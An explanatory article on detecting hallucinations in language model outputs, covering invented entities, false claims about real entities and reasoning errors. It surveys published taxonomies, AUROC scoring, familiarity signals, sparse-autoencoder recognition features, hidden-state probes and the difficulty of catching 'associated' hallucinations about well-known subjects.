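# Detecting false claims about real entities and reasoning errors in language model outputs

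## What separates an invented entity, a false claim about a real one and a reasoning error?

A language model, a program that continues text, sometimes produces output that looks credible but is factually wrong or departs from the material in the prompt. Researchers call such output a hallucination. The term covers failures that have little in common. A model may cite a court case that never took place, give a real president the wrong birthplace, or draw a conclusion that does not follow from correct figures. Hallucination detection is the attempt to flag such output automatically before someone relies on it. A detector that catches most errors of one kind can miss most errors of another because of how models produce text.

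### How a model writes

Models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This random draw, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers on different runs.

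A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that "Barack Obama was born in" has only two possible continuations, and that at a temperature (T) of 1 Honolulu has a probability of 80% and Chicago 20%, odds of 4 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and Chicago comes up about 6% of the time. At T = 2 they fall to 2 to 1, and Chicago comes up a third of the time. As T approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token. At every temperature, the program relies on which words tend to follow which and never checks the sentence against the facts.

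The model computes these scores from the input through a stack of layers, each of which represents each token as a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. Researchers with access to the model's internals can read hidden states directly and train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses about the simplest probe possible: p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A probe learns whatever regularity separates the two groups of labelled examples, which may be truth or something that merely correlates with truth in the training set.

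### What would refute each error

An invented entity is a person, work, case, citation or similar thing that a model names but that does not exist. For example, a model might support a legal argument with *Tessenbrook v. Marlowe Freight*, a 1987 appeal that no court ever heard. The error is in the name itself, so everything the model adds about the ruling is baseless, and there is no correct ruling to put in its place.

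Showing that an entity is invented requires searching for it and finding nothing, and that result is only as reliable as the register searched. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), limits the risk of error by mixing existing names of animals, plants and medicines into new ones, such as "Penapis lusitanica", and checking them against a fixed reference list. For *PhantomBench*, which covers a wider range, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 invented terms and entities from parts of real ones and removed any whose exact wording appeared in a text collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens. But something can exist even if the exact phrase for it never appears in the collection. "Levamisole dermatitis" passed this filter, yet levamisole is a real drug with known effects on the skin, so a dermatologist could use the phrase and mean something by it.

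A false claim about a real entity gives something that exists a wrong attribute, or a wrong relation to something else that exists. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes the example "Barack Obama was born in Chicago". Both names are real, and a search for them together finds matches because Obama worked in Chicago as a community organiser and later taught law there. Finding the error requires checking his place of birth, which is Honolulu, and changing one word corrects the sentence. Cheang and colleagues contrast this example with a completion they treat as correct, that Obama studied in Chicago. That completion may be the same kind of error, since his degrees are from Columbia and Harvard.

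A shop assistant might say that a price cut by 20% and then raised by 20% is back where it started. This is a reasoning error. Both percentages are correct, but the rise applies to a smaller base than the cut did, so a price of 100 falls to 80 and then rises by 16 to 96. The claim contains no wrong name to look up in an encyclopedia, but a reader can refute it by redoing the inference.

A reasoning error is a step that does not follow from what precedes it, though the final answer can still be right. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes gets the correct fraction by an invalid method, and checking only the answer would miss the error. A valid inference can also rest on a false claim, as in "Obama was born in Chicago, Chicago is in Illinois, so he was born in Illinois." Checking only the logic would miss the false birthplace.

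### Real is not the same as familiar

Whether an entity exists does not depend on any model, whereas familiarity is how much a particular model has learned about the entity, which depends largely on how often it appeared in that model's training text. Existence and familiarity often go together, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from treating them as the same thing.

| | Familiar to the model | Unfamiliar to the model |
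|---|---|---|
| Real | Barack Obama | A provincial judge with a handful of web pages |
| Not real | Sherlock Holmes; sometimes an invented name made of well-known parts | "Simven Trellock" |

The name "Simven Trellock" comes from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which studies which entities models treat as real. Its test set has separate groups of real, fictional and made-up entities, with roughly fifty in each. It separates the last two because Sherlock Holmes and Trellock are both unreal, but only Holmes is widely discussed in a model's training data. Mentioning a fictional character is an error only when the model presents the character as a historical person.

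Many real entities are unfamiliar to language models. Cheang and colleagues took subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so the subjects exist. They grouped the subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views and asked LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, to complete statements about them. The model answered correctly 5% of the time for the least-viewed group. A warning that the model does not know the subject would have been useful in nearly all those cases, but it would have been wrong to warn that the subject does not exist.

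Clean examples of invented entities are harder to find, since an invented name need only resemble known ones. Jung and Gonen create such names by attaching a frequent pattern to a rarer element, as in "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". Two fluent English speakers rated the invented entities about as plausible as rare real ones, though noticeably less specific. Six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered questions about the full set. They accepted the invention as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it exists, and in 33.4% when asked what it means, a question that presupposes its existence. Over all questions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Models that declined more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on existing ones.

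None of this helps detect a false claim about Obama's birthplace. Obama is a very familiar entity, but that is no evidence that the stated city is correct.

### Where published schemes draw the lines

Several research groups have sorted hallucinations into types, but some of their labels are misleading. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes six types of factual hallucination in models of the ChatGPT and Llama 2 generation. Its "entity error" means a wrong person, date, place or object in an otherwise sensible answer, rather than an invented entity. An example is dating the announcement of the Nokia 3510 phone to October 2002 instead of March 2002. A "relation error" states a wrong relation between entities, such as the claim that the human body contains more calcium than oxygen. The paper puts a book that nobody can find, *Cognitive Foundations of Social Behavior*,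 under a separate heading, "unverifiability".

GPT-4 labeled each statement true, false or unknown, and Li and colleagues counted only the false ones as hallucinations. An invented book title that GPT-4 labeled unknown would therefore not have counted toward the hallucination rate.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, use a finer classification with eleven types, four of them factual. A factual recall error gets a single fact wrong, such as saying that Messi still plays for Barcelona. A factual inference error garbles several facts at once, for example by confusing two periods or reversing cause and effect. A fabricated entity has no basis in reality. In their example, an underwater crystal network called the "Sapphire Lattice" supposedly makes tropical seas turquoise. Fictional attribution attaches an unsupported story or quotation to a real person or thing. Despite its name, the factual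 inference error has little to do with logic. Xu and colleagues put flawed reasoning, together with self-contradiction, under "contradiction within output content".

| Example | Li and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A court case that does not exist | Unverifiability | Fabricated entity |
| "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" | Entity error | Factual recall error |
| "Cut by 20%, raised by 20%, back where it started" | No type of its own; relation error comes nearest | Contradiction within output content, with some strain |

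The price example fits neither scheme well. Under the 2024 scheme, it could count as a wrong quantitative relation, which hides the faulty step. Under the 2025 scheme, the definition mentions flawed reasoning, but the annotation criteria require two parts of the output to contradict each other, and the sentence about the price contradicts only arithmetic. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) comes closer to a three-way split because it separates factual contradiction, factual fabrication and logical inconsistency.

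Some cases would be hard to classify under any scheme. Suppose a model credits a real researcher with a paper that does not exist. The sentence makes a false claim about a real person and also contains an invented work. The criteria of Xu and colleagues point to "fabricated entity", because a fictional attribution must not introduce anything new. If the paper exists but somebody else wrote it, the same sentence is a factual recall error. If the title is a slightly garbled version of a real one, it is unclear whether the model has misnamed a paper or made one up. The researcher's publication list would refute the claim in all three cases but would not show which kind of error the model made.

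False claims and reasoning errors are also hard to tell apart. One of the relation errors in *The Dawn After the Dark* is the statement that the musician Aaron Gillespie was born before Nathan Leone. The model may have had a birth date wrong, or it may have had both dates right and compared them incorrectly. A reader can't tell which from the sentence alone and would need to see the model's reasoning steps written out.

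Human annotators have these difficulties too. Two annotators who independently judged whether planted errors fitted the definitions in the HAD test set agreed about 81% of the time. The types are still worth separating, because a detector can be much better at identifying one than another. The 14-billion-parameter detector that Xu and colleagues trained correctly labelled 55 of 74 fabricated entities, but only 21 of 66 factual recall errors and 9 of 54 factual inference errors. It often labelled the ones it missed as free of hallucination. Xu and colleagues attribute these misses to the detector's lack of background knowledge. The gap between types is large, but the groups are small and GPT-4o planted the errors, so natural mistakes might give other proportions.

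Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, draws a similar distinction using only the wording of answers. A sentence encoder represents each text as a point in space and is trained to place texts with similar vocabulary and subject matter close together. An invented institution or mechanism can move an answer away from the region where sensible answers lie. A false answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia stays in the same region as the correct answer, Canberra. Marín's claim that such substitutions can't be separated from correct answers is a working hypothesis without a general proof, and Marín allows that one answer can show more than one type of error.

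### Detectors and their scores

Detectors differ in what they examine. Familiarity signals measure how well a model knows the entity it is writing about, using internal recognition features or the entity's popularity. Consistency checks sample several answers to one question and treat disagreement as a sign of error. The best known, semantic entropy, measures how widely the answers vary in meaning. Probes compute a score from the model's hidden states, sometimes while the model is still writing. Other methods check claims against outside evidence from a search engine, a document collection or a database. Step verifiers check each step of a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. These categories can overlap, since a probe may in effect have learned familiarity. A detector's target also limits what it can find. Obeso and colleagues, whose probes look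 for fabricated entities, acknowledge that a wrong relation between real entities contains no fabricated entity.

Most detectors give each answer a suspicion score. Their quality is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

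Using the detector requires choosing a threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of right answers that score above it. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector catches one of the two wrong answers and flags no right ones. At 0.35, it catches both wrong answers but also flags the right answer that scored 0.6, a false positive rate of one in three. The AUROC is 0.83 at both thresholds.

AUROC also averages over all the errors in the test set, so it depends on how common each type is. For example, a detector could rank every invented court case above every correct answer, for an AUROC of 1, but do no better than chance on wrong birthplaces. With the same correct answers, its overall AUROC would be 0.75 if the two errors were equally common and 0.95 if nine in ten errors were invented cases.

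## How do detectors recognise an invented or unfamiliar entity?

Looking up every name in a long answer is slow, because a single sentence can hold dozens of claims and each may need several searches. Much of the work on invented entities therefore starts with the model's familiarity with each entity. A model that has learned little about a person or drug has little to draw on when describing them, so low familiarity is a reason to suspect the description. Researchers have estimated familiarity from public statistics, the model's own explanations and its hidden states. Some later detectors also learn from entities that another system has looked up.

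### Popularity

The simplest way to estimate a model's familiarity with an entity is to measure the entity's popularity, which doesn't require running the model. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a proxy for how often people write about it. Counting mentions in the training text would be more direct, but the developers of models such as GPT-3 do not publish that text, and matching names across billions of tokens takes a lot of computation. A system can also look up page views from the question alone, before the model answers.

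Mallen and colleagues tested how well a subject's popularity predicts the accuracy of a model's answers, using about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata facts. The questions covered 16 kinds of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, its davinci-003 version answered 19% correctly, only slightly more than the 16% for a much smaller model with 20 billion parameters. Increasing model size had mostly improved accuracy on popular subjects.

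The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for davinci-003 and 0.1 for one of the smallest models. Even a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation unexplained. For questions about which country something belongs to, popularity did not predict correctness, because the models also did well on obscure subjects. A name often reveals the country, so a model can guess correctly about a place it has never learned about.

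Mallen and colleagues used a subject's popularity to decide when a model should consult Wikipedia. Retrieving a passage only for less popular subjects raised accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. Retrieving for every question was worse, because a misleading passage could make the model wrong on a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. GPT-3 is long out of date, but Cheang and colleagues measured only 5% accuracy for LLaMA-3-8B on little-viewed subjects, which suggests that newer models, at least small ones, still have trouble with them.

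A page-view count can't settle whether an entity exists, and it is the same for every model, whatever each one has learned.

### Guessing a concept back from its explanation

*Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (Luo, Xiao and Ma, 2023) introduces Self-Familiarity, a method that tests whether a model is familiar with the concepts in a question before it answers. A program picks out the specialised concepts and asks the model to explain each one in a short paragraph. It then deletes the concept's name from the explanation and asks the model what the remaining text is related to. The familiarity score is the probability of the most likely reply that contains the original name. This score should be low if the model invented the explanation, because the model should then have no strong learned link from the explanation back to the name.

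When a question contains several concepts, the program takes a weighted average of their familiarity scores. The concept with the rarest words counts most, and each later one counts half as much as the one before. For example, if a question about combining the drugs Beyfortus and amoxicillin gives scores of 0.1 and 0.7, the weights are 2 to 1 and the overall score is (2 × 0.1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.3. The system withholds the answer if the overall score falls below a threshold set on widely known concepts. Beyfortus was newly approved when Luo and colleagues tried it on Vicuna-13B, an open model. Without background information, Vicuna gave false information about the drug and could not recover its name from its own explanation. It answered correctly once a search engine had supplied some background.

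The main test used 515 questions about 106 real concepts and 74 invented ones, drawn from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Self-Familiarity reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 on four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Asking a model directly whether it recognised the concepts scored between 0.51 and 0.81. GPT-4 supplied the familiarity labels for the real concepts by comparing each model's explanation with a reference. When human raters supplied the labels for Vicuna instead, Self-Familiarity's score fell slightly to 0.89.

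Those figures measure how well the method predicts unfamiliarity. Luo and colleagues counted a question as likely to cause hallucination if it contained a concept the model explained badly, and they treated every invented concept as unfamiliar by definition. They did not score whether the model's eventual answer was right. The method would also miss a false claim about a famous person. For example, a model that described Obama as the 44th president of the United States and wrongly said he was born in Chicago would still easily recover his name from the description.

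### Recognition features inside the model

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for familiarity in hidden states. Few of the numbers in a hidden state mean anything on their own. To break the state into more readable parts, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a hidden state x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

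x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, aⱼ is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding x inaccurately and for every aⱼ that is not zero. The result is a dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active on any given token. Researchers call these directions features, and can often tell what one stands for by looking at the text on which it is active.

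Ferrando and colleagues tested which entities two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, knew. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model to complete facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a song's album. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded those with exactly one right. The labels are rough, since a model can guess a fact correctly, or know an entity but miss the few facts tested. Every entity in the set exists, so "unknown" means real but unfamiliar.

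For each feature, they then measured how often it was active on the last token of a name:

separation score = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.7 (0.8 − 0.1). Reversing the subtraction gives the score for a "known" feature. To find features that worked for more than one kind of entity, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs and chose the feature with the highest minimum. They excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features appeared in the middle layers.

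The "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B was selected using only real entities, but it was also active on distorted names such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, and added Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The "unknown" feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, the "known" feature was active on 22% of them. Some titles may have matched phrases in the training text, but a detector that relied on the "unknown" feature alone would have missed a quarter to nearly half of them.

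In ordinary web text, the features' correlation with token probability was never above 0.07 in the three models. This suggests that the features were not merely responding to the less predictable tokens in rare names.

### Changing what the model recognises

A feature can correlate with ignorance without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They changed the hidden state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question:

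x_new = x + αdⱼ

Here α sets the strength of the push, which was about twice as large as the hidden state. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity, and could make the model claim ignorance of a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction lowered refusals slightly. In one case, it led the model to make up an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, instead of declining the question. Altering the weights so that no part of the model could write in the "unknown" direction sharply reduced refusals.

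The chat model evidently uses the signal, even though the autoencoders were trained on the version without chat training. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" direction did not reduce refusals. Researchers at Anthropic later traced a related circuit in one of the company's Claude models that is involved in declining questions about unknown names.

The intervention is also imprecise. Gemma 2 2B lacked information about Leo Barnhorst, a real player, and without the intervention it gave his birthplace as Berlin. At a strength of 400, it responded that it couldn't find any information about him. At 500, still within the range used in the experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player.

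Attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, are part of the mechanism. Some heads in Gemma 2 2B retrieve facts about a named entity for use in the answer, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for well-known names, which would make stored facts harder to retrieve. The evidence was weaker in Gemma 2 9B, where the top "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, though the next-best feature did so in nine.

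Gemma's answers about whether it knew an entity were less reliable than its hidden states. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "yes" even for unknown ones.

### A separate signal for wrong answers

A model can recognise a name and still be unable to answer a particular question about it. In a further experiment, Ferrando and colleagues excluded all refusals and compared questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong. This time they read the hidden state after the whole question, just before the answer, and looked for the features whose average strength differed most between the two groups.

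The best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. Its F1 score was 0.72, using a threshold chosen on separate data. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of errors that the detector flags. The test left out basketball players because the model refused to answer nearly all questions about them. In ordinary text, the feature was also active on passages about undisclosed or unsettled matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It therefore seems to represent something broader than an unfamiliar name.

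### Training a probe on checked entities

Obeso and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Ferrando's, started from looked-up facts instead of the model's own knowledge. They had a model write long answers full of names, had a second model check those names, and trained a probe to predict the verdicts from the first model's hidden states.

The requests used to collect model outputs were chosen to draw out many errors. An existing set called LongFact supplied 2,280 requests for facts, and about ten times as many were newly written about specialised topics, biographies, research with references and landmark court cases. The legal requests covered only famous cases because the models often declined to discuss lesser-known ones, and a refusal contains nothing to label.

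Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations in each answer. It marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated. Its instructions required each entity to be both real and correct in its sentence, so a real institution in the wrong place could be labelled hallucinated. The marked text was sometimes a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

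The probe gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Obeso and colleagues call this the span-max rule. If the tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.05, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.85, the phrase scores 0.85. Averaging would give about 0.29 and hide an error in only the final digits.

Training follows the same idea. The probe minimises

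L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

where pᵢ is the probability for token i, y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and s runs over the labelled entities. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label. The first sum judges every token separately, with ten times the weight on tokens inside an entity. The second judges only the highest-scoring token in each entity. Over the course of training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe begins with plentiful token-by-token feedback and ends by concentrating on the most telling token.

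A linear probe reads the model's hidden states and leaves the model unchanged. A LoRA probe also adds small trainable adjustments to the model's layers, which makes errors easier to detect but can change the model's output. Without a limit on those changes, the altered Llama-3.1-8B won only 36% of comparisons with the original, as judged by GPT-4.1. A penalty for departing from the original token probabilities raised this to 53%, with almost no loss in detection.

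### How well the probes did

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with several measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, followed by the share of errors caught at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Test set | LoRA probe | Linear probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: long factual answers | 0.90; 72% | 0.87; 65% | 0.71; 39% |
| HealthBench: long medical answers | 0.91; 71% | 0.87; 65% | 0.60; 26% |
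| TriviaQA: short trivia answers | 0.98; 95% | 0.95; 86% | 0.81; 55% |
| MATH: mathematics problems | 0.88; 65% | 0.86; 69% | 0.79; 40% |

The probes' training data included no medical or mathematical answers from the HealthBench and MATH test sets. Their lead was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where semantic entropy matched the linear probe on MATH at about 0.85, and a simple measure of next-token uncertainty beat the probe on TriviaQA, 0.94 to 0.92.

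Semantic entropy scores low on long answers partly because it is hard to apply there. Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings varied. After a phrase such as "she also worked with", several different names could all be correct, so variation need not signal an error. The TriviaQA test kept only questions that the model got right five times out of five or wrong five times out of five. Leaving out questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong probably makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, so the scores could be lower on an ordinary mix.

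Obeso and colleagues pointed a model to one of its own sentences and asked whether it contained a hallucination. This self-check worked much less well on long answers, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68, than on trivia, where the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89.

A detector that catches about 70% of hallucinated entities while flagging 10% of correct ones is a real advance over the alternatives, but Obeso and colleagues considered it too unreliable for practical use. They stopped Llama-3.3-70B whenever the detector's score for any token in its answer exceeded 0.5, and had it admit ignorance instead. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy among the questions it still answered rose from 28% to 50%. Out of every 100 questions asked, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but right answers also fell by more than half, from about 21 to 10.

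### How good are the labels?

A probe trained and tested on Claude's verdicts inherits Claude's mistakes. One human annotator independently looked up 50 of the marked entities and agreed with Claude's label for 84% of them. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%.

Obeso and colleagues also tested the labelling system on rephrased Wikipedia passages in which they had planted 904 mistakes, such as altered dates and misattributed quotations. The system found 729 of the mistakes, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly judged every planted mistake that it selected for checking, and missed the others because it never selected them. Facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than the obscure details in a model's own answers, so the labels may be less accurate on natural errors.

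Labelling errors like these limit how much any score can show. If a probe flags an invented paper that Claude wrongly marked as supported, the test counts that correct flag as a false positive. However, relabelling 224 answers with the stronger Claude Opus 4 raised the probes' AUROC by only about 0.01. This suggests that the two labellers largely agree, though two related models could make the same mistakes.

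### Familiarity and truth

A recognition feature read at a name cannot distinguish a true claim from a false one later in the sentence. A model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Obama", and any recognition feature there, is the same whether the sentence goes on to say that he was born in Honolulu or in Chicago. The probe of Obeso and colleagues may be able to tell the two claims apart, because it takes its reading at the word "Chicago" and its training labels depend on whether Chicago is the right city in that sentence.

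It is harder to tell whether a probe trained on truth labels has learned to detect errors or only obscure subjects. If most of the errors in its training answers concern obscure subjects, it can score well by detecting obscurity. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the probes did about equally well on dates, people and organisations, which is some evidence against this. The number 1946 is familiar to any model, so recognising the token itself can't show whether the year is wrong. But the hidden state at "1946" also carries information about the person in the sentence, so the probe could still be responding to that person's obscurity.

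Another experiment suggests that the probes depend partly on familiarity. Obeso and colleagues had models read text written by other models and applied each reading model's own probe. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on text the reading model had written itself, so the signal does not depend on having written the text. However, every probe did worse on text from larger models. They suggest that larger models state correct facts that the smaller reading model lacks the knowledge to verify. A detector that flags a correct claim because its own model hasn't learned the fact is still partly measuring familiarity. Neither the average AUROC nor these experiments isolate the hardest case for such a detector, which is false answers about well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues call these associated hallucinations.

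The probes do not explicitly target reasoning errors or wrong relations between real entities, although the data includes some relational errors as longer marked phrases. Obeso and colleagues take the MATH result as a hint that the probe may have learned a broader signal of correctness.

That result does not show that the probe found the step that went wrong, because the test checked only the final answer to each problem and gave the whole solution the score of its most suspicious token. Using the highest token score also tends to give longer solutions higher scores, since every extra token is another chance of a high value. If Llama writes more on the problems it gets wrong, length could account for part of the AUROC. Uncertainty about hard problems could account for more, and semantic entropy, which does not use hidden states, reached 0.79 on the same test.

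### Later versions

Later work has mostly changed the probe or widened what it detects. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) compares linear probes with small neural networks on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and finds that both clearly beat token-level uncertainty. This supports the finding that hidden states hold useful information, but the paper trains its probes on entity annotations built from the same two sets of prompts, so it isn't an independent check on the labels.

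*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where each entity begins and ends, by predicting whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same entity. A second probe combines the entity's tokens in a learned way to predict whether the entity is hallucinated. After an entity is flagged, two more probes grade the model's correction or retraction of its claim. Their outputs can then serve as rewards in training. This makes the errors a probe misses more important, because the model gets no reward for avoiding them.

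*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts a score for every token in an answer instead of focusing on entities. Large models such as GPT-5 supply the reference labels, and the main measures are precision, recall and F1 over tokens, which are not comparable with the AUROC for whole entities. A twelve-token invented citation counts twelve times as much as a one-token wrong year, so a detector could score well by finding long fabrications while missing many short factual errors.

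## Why do false claims about well-known entities escape these detectors?

A familiarity signal does not flag mistakes about people familiar to the model. A probe could still catch these mistakes if the model's hidden states differed between true and false answers. Whether they differ depends on how the model retrieves facts.

### Three stages of recall

Cheang and colleagues build on Mor Geva and colleagues' 2023 account of factual recall, in which a model completes a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" in three stages. In the early layers, the hidden states at the tokens of the name come to encode attributes that the model has learned to associate with Obama, such as his profession and the places he has lived. In the middle layers, attention heads carry this information to the last token of the prompt, "of", where the model predicts the next word. In the upper layers, the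 model extracts the city of birth, ideally Honolulu, and gives the matching token a high score.

An obscure name gives the later stages little information to use. For example, a model might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". The hidden states at her name hold almost nothing about her, so the answer comes mainly from the rest of the prompt, which calls for a city. Recognition features like those Ferrando and colleagues found can help with this kind of failure.

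The hidden states at Obama's name contain a lot of information, including some about Chicago, because the two names often occur together in training text. This association can lead the model to answer "Chicago" both to "Barack Obama taught law in the city of", where it is true, and to "Barack Obama was born in the city of", where it is false. The rest of the prompt should lead the model to the right attribute, but none of the three stages checks the result against a record of his birthplace. If the association with Chicago is stronger than the one with Honolulu, the model retrieves the wrong city through the same process it would use to retrieve the right one.

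Cheang and colleagues therefore expected hidden states to reveal whether a model was drawing on what it had learned about the subject, regardless of whether the answer was true.

### Sorting wrong answers by their dependence on the subject

To test this, they turned Wikidata facts into 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They chose these relations because each has one checkable answer that a model can't easily guess from the person's name. The test didn't cover birthplaces, so the example of Obama and Chicago only illustrates the argument. A comparable error on these prompts might be naming a famous politician's brother as his father.

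LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, two small open models from 2024 without chat training, completed the prompts by choosing the most likely token at each step. A program compared the name or date in each answer with Wikidata, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged the answers that did not match exactly.

Cheang and colleagues then measured how much each wrong answer depended on its subject. They blocked attention to the subject's tokens, so that later tokens could no longer draw information from them, and compared the model's output probabilities before and after. If P is the original distribution and Q the one after blocking, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

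JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) measures how far P is from M. With logarithms to base 2, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 90% and Honolulu 10%. If blocking the name reverses these figures, JS is 0.53. If Chicago only falls to 80%, JS is about 0.01, and the answer evidently owed little to the name.

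A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if its JS was above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. The threshold is strict because it is the average for correct answers, and some correct answers must fall below it. A wrong answer can therefore depend on its subject as much as many correct answers do and still count as unassociated. The correct answers were not sorted this way, so they may include some lucky guesses.

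### What the detectors could tell apart

Cheang and colleagues tested five detectors on each kind of hallucination separately. Three were probes, which read the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, the attention from the last token to the name, or the hidden state at the last token. Of the other two, one used the probability of the answer and the other used the subject's Wikipedia page views. They trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, tested on 200 of each, and averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of hallucination from correct answers.

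| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 or 0.59 | 0.81 or 0.89 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 or 0.57 | 0.84 or 0.81 |

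A cell has two figures where two tables in the paper disagree. With either figure, every detector did well on unassociated hallucinations, and none did well on associated ones.

With the threshold at 0.5, the last-token probe on LLaMA caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowered the false positive rate to 23%, but the probe then caught only 43% of these hallucinations. Mixing both kinds in the training data did not help either, as it lowered the AUROC on unassociated hallucinations from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

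Answer probability fails to flag these claims because the model can be just as confident in an associated hallucination as in a correct answer. Asked to name a person's father, the model spreads its probability over many names if the person is obscure, but concentrates it on a few if the person is well-connected, whether or not those names are correct.

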